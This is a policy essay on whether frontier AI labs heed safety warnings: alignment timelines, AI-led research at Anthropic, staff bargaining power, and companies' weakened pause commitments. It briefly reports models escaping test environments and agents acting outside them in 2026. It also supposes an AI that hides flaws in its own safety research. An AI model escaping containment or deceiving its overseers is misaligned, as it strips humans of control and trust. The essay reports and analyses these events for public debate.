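Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think companies are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent machine, even with AI doing some of the work. Amodei disagrees and thinks AI companies can build AI safely. Neither has data on how long alignment takes, because nobody has aligned a superintelligent machine.

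AI will speed up safety research too, as those who share Amodei's optimism often argue, but this doesn't help much if capabilities research speeds up equally. Suppose safety research needs ten more years at today's pace and dangerous AI is two years away. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, safety research still needs five years, and dangerous AI is one year away. To finish in time, safety research would have to speed up five times as much as capabilities research. It might speed up somewhat more, because capabilities research also has to wait for new data centres and long training runs. But the difficulty of judging whether a model is trustworthy slows safety research.

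Anthropic's use of its computing power offers a little support for the optimists. During one week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety's share was about 12% in the part of that work that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these low estimates because it left out work that served both safety and capabilities. It also says safety research generally needs less computing than training a frontier model. The figures show that the company can direct its AI towards safety, but they don't measure the quality of the research.

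People also have to trust the AI that does the research. Anthropic says it is least certain whether alignment would be solvable if AI fully designed its successors, The Decoder reports. Rare flaws might build up over generations, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lost control. An AI that hid such flaws could produce safety research that looked excellent but was wrong.

### How much of the research AI now does

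Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached recursive self-improvement and doesn't regard it as inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In September 2026, the company published an estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

To produce the estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how the company does each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude grader rated the result on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). AI "leads" when it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. No category reached 5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90%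 of the work. The distinction between collaborating and leading matters because an AI that leads makes more of the important decisions, such as what to research next (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

A model could easily misjudge its own contribution, and no outsider had checked these ratings when Anthropic published them. Staff surveys have problems too. In May, METR (2026) criticised one of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. If Anthropic used the same method both times, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be all error. But AI may lead many routine tasks and few important ones, so its share of the progress could be smaller than its 26% share of the work.

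METR's study suggests that this was still the case in October. According to Globaia's summary, most of the acceleration came from AI helping researchers. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

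AI's judgement is improving as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched human judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

People also disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. A researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress this way would take about a 40-fold staff speed-up, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary speed-up at about fivefold. If progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, mostly because of AI, Redwood's figure looks closer to the truth.

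### What automation does to researchers' leverage

A lab that needs its researchers has to care whether they leave, but their departure matters less as AI does more of their work. Hiring at Anthropic gives some evidence that this has begun. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior roles made up a shrinking share of its technical hiring. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

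For now, though, automation may make some people harder to replace. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that managers increasingly wanted staff with good judgement. If a lab has thousands of agents and few people able to direct them, those few could do the lab a lot of damage by walking out. Junior staff would lose their leverage before senior researchers did.

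Staff also lose the chance to object to work they never see. In the past, an engineer had to write each piece of code and could refuse. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Automated systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and only the 50 or so most urgent went to a person.

By the AI Futures Project's definition, a company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather give up its human researchers than its AI, so the researchers' threats to resign would have little force. If the project's forecast is right, researchers have about a year left to use their bargaining power.

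### Experts and scarce workers

Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examined that power in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which covers six years of campaigns by AI researchers and tech workers. He analyzed them as an "epistemic community", political scientists' term for a network of experts who share some values and an understanding of a problem. Governments turn to such experts when they don't understand a technical question, and the experts have most influence when they agree. He also analyzed them as workers, who could demand changes as well as high salaries because companies wanted far more AI specialists than they could find. Belfield attributed the campaigns' success to this scarcity and to a coherent shared culture.

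His best example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen people resigned. In June Google said it would not renew its contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The staff largely agreed, and Google could not easily have replaced the specialists among them. They also asked for something narrow, as biologists had in 1974. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

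Staff at OpenAI had even more leverage in November 2023. The company's non-profit board, which had a duty to put humanity's interests ahead of investors', dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who was also one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Altman was back within five days, and three of those four directors, including Sutskever, left the board.

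Staff used the kind of bargaining power Belfield described, but they used it against the only body that could have ordered the company to stop. This isn't a clear case of ignoring a safety warning, because the board never said that a particular danger had made it act, and its failure to explain itself helped to turn staff against it. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Scarcity gives researchers bargaining power whatever their aims. To use it for caution, they would need a shared view of the danger. The surveys found that their views varied widely, though the 2026 staff statement suggests that more of them now agree.

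The workers in these two cases also had less to lose than researchers striking against dangerous research would. Google's staff could win and carry on with other projects, and OpenAI's staff were guaranteed jobs at Microsoft, where they could have done the same work. Researchers who refused to build more capable models would be giving up the work itself, so a job offer from a rival to build them elsewhere would not help.

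### Has the moment passed?

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment research won't succeed in time, but that governments can still act. In their 2025 book they argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent machine, and that an international ban is the only way to survive. MIRI, where both work, had already shifted most of its effort from technical research to persuading politicians and the public. Their case depends on alignment being as hard as they say, whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 or 2035. Most researchers are less pessimistic about how hard alignment is.

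Hinton is less certain about both the danger and the remedy. In late 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%. He didn't sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause because he thought other countries would carry on. He has mostly argued for making companies spend much more on safety, but in 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. So although he doubts that people will stop, he doesn't think they have lost the ability to do so.

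Bengio signed both documents, and he also thinks researchers can still choose a different design. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without goals of its own. If it works, such a system could help check more dangerous ones. Of these positions, his leaves the most for researchers to do. It also depends the most on the short forecasts being wrong, because LawZero needs time to catch up with companies that spend far more.

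Others reject the question of how much time is left. LeCun thinks no deadline is approaching because today's models are a dead end. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to control AI over decades, mainly through how people deploy it, so there would be no single moment after which it is too late. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and argues that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

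By a rough calculation, Andreessen's argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, that is about one sixty-seventh of the risk, while someone who agrees with LeCun that the risk is effectively zero would see six million deaths and no benefit.

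## Promises and conduct: what companies did from 2023 to mid-2026

A company that takes a warning seriously should eventually give up some time or money to act on it. From 2023 to mid-2026, AI companies kept many of the safety promises that required little of either. But OpenAI and Anthropic reserved in advance the option not to keep promises that might have required them to halt work on a model.

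### Four public warnings

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No lab announced a pause. In May, Google told its developer conference that it was training Gemini, a model intended to compete with GPT-4. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in March, and he launched it in July.

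Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI was complying with the letter, because Altman also complained that it lacked technical nuance, and OpenAI had its own reasons to wait after just finishing a huge model. Rivals took until early 2024 to release a model clearly better than GPT-4, so someone who looked only at releases might have thought the pause had happened.

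In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made it more respectable to worry about extinction, and it may have encouraged Britain to hold the first international summit on AI safety that November. But the signatories didn't specify who should do what, so the statement contained no commitments they could break.

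In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up contracts that forbid criticism, to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after internal channels failed. A month earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within about a week of that report, before the letter appeared, so the press deserves much of the credit.

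The letter was still followed by more visible change than the other warnings, though it may not have caused that change. In its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now invites any employee to report suspected violations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) rules out contracts that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. California has since given whistleblowers at frontier labs some legal protection. However, these measures require little of companies. Anthropic's promise also doesn't cover confidential information, which the letter's signatories wanted staff to be able to disclose as a last resort.

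In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, to be lifted only with scientific agreement and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, but no head of a frontier lab did. Two weeks later, Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence". No company said it had changed its plans because of the statement.

### Promises to governments

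In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run). The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found that companies were doing more red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and more watermarking of AI-generated content, but it was unclear how much of this they would have done without the commitments.

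Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had by then made the eight commitments. They used a detailed checklist based on the commitments and gave companies credit only for behaviour they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average in the published version of the study was 54%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

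A company could score zero because its security is poor, or because its security is good but it doesn't disclose the details, as a bank might not. OpenAI's high score is also weak evidence of restraint, because none of the eight promises required a company to hold back a model or spend a particular amount on safety. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that no binding American rules required the companies to keep their promises.

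Sixteen companies, later joined by four others, promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish frontier safety policies before the next summit, in February 2025. These policies state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

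Many companies did write policies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with a policy by early 2026, including Anthropic, which published the first in 2023. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Not every revision has weakened a policy. Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 added a new set of capability levels to track.

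SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated 12 of the policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries and scored them between 8% and 35%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its outside reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for preparing for existential risk.

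Both organisations want companies to do much more about AI risk, and the institute organised two of the warnings described above, so they are not neutral examiners. A company could reasonably object that nobody knows what a good plan for controlling superhuman AI looks like, but that objection also makes it harder to justify building such AI.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company made an unusually specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem.

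Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members into other research groups, saying this would help it meet its safety goals. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

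The pledge did have some effect. For ten months OpenAI had a prominent team that published alignment research and gave money to outside researchers, and some of that work continued elsewhere in the company. But the pledge had no timetable that outsiders could check, and its wording was ambiguous. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 is a fixed amount, so if the company's total doubled every year, that amount would be 1.25% of the total four years later. A team expecting a fifth of each year's supply and a finance department that had promised a fifth of one year's could both believe they were right. Even under the less generous reading, the people *Fortune* spoke to said the team got too little.

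### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that risk scale with two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could help someone cause severe harm in a familiar way, such as with a known biological weapon, and needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could cause severe harm in an entirely new way and also needs safeguards during development.

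The most controversial change allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

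OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could help. This is partly right, because if anyone can already get help with a weapon from one model, a second model's refusal prevents less harm. But once a dangerous model is on the market, almost any single addition to the danger looks small, so the condition about overall risk may not restrain OpenAI much. The condition about staying more protective than the rival sets no minimum, because it depends on what the rival does. Suppose every company has such a clause and safeguards run from 0 to 10. If one company drops to 2, the clause lets all the others drop to 3, so the least careful company would largely set the standard for the industry.

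Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, who saw the new framework as a sign that a race to the bottom was speeding up (Fortune, 2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI hasn't relaxed anything just by adopting the clause, and it has promised to say so if it does.

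OpenAI also removed mass persuasion from the dangers its framework covers. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and was better handled by other policies, such as its ban on using its tools for political campaigning. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from around the same time that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests so that testing could keep up with its more frequent model improvements. It could instead have let testing set the pace and released models less often.

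Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group. In 2025 the company said it had no model with Critical capability and expected to revise the framework again before it had one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), it said it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model.

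### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Its original scaling policy borrowed from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) specified the safeguards needed for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

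Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The only exception concerning rivals was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless "bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic weakened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it replaced the emergency exception with a much broader one, in a footnote. The new exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

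In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and it had already named some of the next capabilities to watch for. But it had not worked out the ASL-4 safeguards, and it would reach ASL-3 within two months. On 14 May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent model theft by employees with access to the systems that run its models. It argued that too few people could steal a model this way to affect the risk much. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

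The policy did affect that release. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical essay from the same day, acknowledges that testers had found the model might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic wasn't certain the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway, including programs that block requests and answers about such weapons. The company later cited this as one of the policy's main successes. It also said the cost had been reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would do if the safeguards were expensive or impossible.

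In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy from the beginning. The table compares the versions.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Anthropic uses temporary measures that are just as strong, or withdraws the model, and pauses training of equally capable models until security is ready | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the danger and lobby for regulation |
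| February 2026 | Anthropic keeps at least its ASL-3 protections and reports the risk, with no general promise to pause | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described the reason as a collective action problem. If the company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

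Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that a more capable model was available before they finished. The company had also hoped governments would step in by the time the most expensive safeguards became necessary, but governments had moved slowly. And it thought no company could meet the highest security standard, meant to stop the best state hackers, without help from national security agencies.

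Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy rewarded the wrong behaviour. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. This is a serious flaw in any rule that a company enforces on itself. It is also an odd defence for Anthropic to offer, since it amounts to saying that people couldn't rely on the company to report a danger if doing so would hurt its business too much.

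The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a model that could dramatically speed up research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control, and Anthropic must match their safeguards before continuing. The company has made no such promise for a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation where a leader cuts safety to stay ahead in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

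The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was getting close to. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to show in writing that it had reduced the risk from any bad goals the model might have to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that point, but said it was becoming hard to be sure. The new threshold is AI that doubles the pace of progress compared with 2018 to 2024. Once AI reaches it, Anthropic now only recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument for safety.

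In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic's board must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. An outside reviewer must check a report only if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. In April 2026, however, the company gave the trust that helps oversee it the power to request further reviews.

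### Whether the pause was ever a promise

People outside the company were angry. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. People continued to argue in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy.

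One critic there recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Others had reportedly relied on it when choosing careers. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for this impression. He said he had never expected a lone company to stop and had always hoped that voluntary policies would lead to regulation. He had written about escape clauses before, and was surprised by how few specific examples people gave of promises they had relied on.

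Another defender argued that the old text had made the conditions for a pause clear, and that changing the text was a separate matter. The critic replied that a commitment you can cancel whenever it becomes inconvenient isn't a commitment. That is too strong to apply to every revision, since a policy for a new technology has to change as people learn more, but Anthropic removed the part that people had most reason to rely on. Another commenter pointed out that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when the company went public, and that Karnofsky would benefit financially through his wife, one of its founders.

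Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to like it more. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new reports, which no other frontier lab publishes in the same structured form. But they think the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that Anthropic thought the danger was real, whereas a report in which the company admits a high risk and then justifies release will get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

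Their argument for honesty is good, but it defends the company's openness about refusing to stop alone more than the refusal itself. The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't keep within its own limits. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, but every company has that freedom.

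### Claude Mythos Preview

That same month Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones that attackers could do great damage with it. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first.

The scaling policy does not seem to have required this. The February rewrite had dropped the earlier references to cyberattacks, which Anthropic had listed in 2025 only as a danger to keep studying. It had also said then that it would consider phased releases for models with advanced hacking skills, which is roughly what it did. So the most visible act of restraint in the period was a choice by the company's leaders, weeks after they had given up their formal promise to pause.

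The evidence of danger was better for Mythos Preview than it had been for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics called that staged release a publicity stunt, and a sceptic could call the caution over Mythos Preview advertising too. However, a review by Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. It was also the first model to break into a small test network run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

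The restraint was narrow and short, like most of the examples from biology. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that pass some risky requests to a weaker model, so defenders had gained about two months. Holding back Mythos Preview delayed sales to ordinary customers, but Anthropic's own staff could still use the model, so it probably did little to slow development of the next one.

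### Why outsiders often can't tell

The cases fall into rough groups, with some doubt about each.

| What changed | Cases | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the restricted release of Mythos Preview, better protection for staff who raise concerns | The companies may have had other reasons, such as reputation, security or the law |
| Conduct, for a time | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Nobody outside knows how much computing power it received |
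| Mainly wording, so far | OpenAI's clause about rivals, Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | The new wording could decide what happens in the next crisis |
| Nothing visible | The 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement, the 2025 statement on superintelligence | A lab may have delayed work without saying so |

It is hard to tell whether companies heed safety warnings, mainly because nobody can see what they would have done without them. When a lab releases a model late, it may be worried about safety, short of chips or still fixing bugs. Whatever the cause, it has reasons to describe the delay as caution. It may also have reasons to hide real caution, because investors and customers might take a delay as a sign of technical trouble.

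The companies also run most of the tests that determine whether their own rules apply. An outsider who reads that a model fell just short of a threshold usually can't repeat the test or see how hard the testers tried to bring out the dangerous behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that the lapses posed little risk and extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six.

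Compliance is hard to study when promises change. If a company drops a demanding promise in February, a researcher who checks its conduct against its policy in March may find that it complies perfectly. The researcher would have to compare the old text with the new one to notice the change, and companies don't always make this easy. Anthropic publishes its old versions and a list of changes, which is why people can criticise its retreat in detail. A company that had never promised to pause would have had nothing to retract and attracted less criticism.

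New laws make it even harder to tell what companies do voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier labs to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. A lab that keeps publishing its safety policy may now simply be obeying the law, and it can't withdraw the policy as freely as it could in 2023.

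## What staff and companies did on their own from July 2026

From July to December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work on their most capable models several times without a government order. In the same months, more than a thousand people at frontier labs signed a public warning about the technology they were building. These events are the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether the field heeds warnings, because the people warned understood the technology, had fresh evidence of trouble and could act within days.

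### The Pacing the Frontier statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement that employees of frontier labs published in late July. It starts from the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If they do, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, so the world may need extra time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

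The staff asked for a way to slow AI development, and left open whether anyone should use it yet. Even someone who wanted AI to advance at full speed in July could have signed, as long as they wanted the option of slowing it later. Some press reports missed this. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opened with the claim that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and gave the actual request one paragraph later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, correctly described a request for a mechanism that could slow development if necessary.

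The statement therefore can't show how many lab employees wanted a slowdown, but some clearly did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment beside the statement, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs his own company, also thought the problem was real but warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

The list grew from just over 1,000 names in July to 1,386 by September. It includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, as well as Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Sutskever signed, as did Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's Superalignment team with him and signed as an Anthropic employee. Most employees did not sign. The four labs in Olson's count of safety staff together had more than 11,000 employees,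 though many of them work in sales or law, and those who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree.

Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours, which makes it an unusual kind of staff pressure. The 2026 signatories asked a government to build something, and their bosses signed alongside them, so neither the staff nor their bosses had to give anything up. The Google employees who objected to Project Maven, by contrast, had asked their own employer to drop a contract.

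The statement may still have mattered because it showed people what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm also creates common knowledge. Schulman also hoped labs would start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

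### A resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

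Coxon said many executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. Two of Anthropic's research leaders then spoke bluntly in public, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check), agreed that extinction was possible within a few years and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

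Amodei responded too, writing "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. By then, five days after the resignation, Coxon's posts had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's had when he left OpenAI in 2024.

Critics told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so the suspicion is reasonable. It doesn't explain Coxon's behaviour well, though, because he accused both of his former employers of irresponsibility when he left. Axios's reporters had also spoken to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened in private. None of this shows that the insiders are right, and Axios conceded that outsiders can't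 check warnings this vague. Marks's remark about seniority fits the names on the July statement, but it is one person's impression, and nobody has published a survey of lab staff by rank.

Richards and colleagues inferred in 2023 that researchers who kept building AI didn't believe it could cause extinction. The replies to Coxon count against that, since Hubinger and Marks say they do believe it and have responded by working on safety inside a company that is still building more capable models. Coxon believed much the same but gave up the work. He was only one pretraining researcher, so his departure can't have slowed Anthropic much. Its main effect was probably to get his colleagues to say publicly what they thought.

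### What each company stopped

OpenAI was the first to slow down publicly. In July, some of its models had got out of a test environment. On 7 August, it decided that its unreleased model Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, a level at which its safety policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release. It announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

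This reversed the companies' usual roles. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some training after incidents of its own, and it gave the details in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

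The table lists the slowdowns of both companies, including those that came later in the autumn.

| Company and month | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Models got out of a test environment | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Other research | Some resumed fairly quickly, and others were still waiting on 18 August |
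| OpenAI, August | The July incident, and signs that Astra might have Critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | No end date given |
| Anthropic, August | Models acted outside test environments | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks, and hacking tests of unreleased models | Less risky reinforcement learning | Several weeks, with some tasks still on hold on 31 August |
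| OpenAI, September | A research model got out of a test environment | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Its commercial business | 11 days, from 20 September |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | Other research, and sales of existing models | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | The same wish for a higher safety standard | Capabilities work by more than 100 technical staff | The rest of its capabilities research | No end date given |
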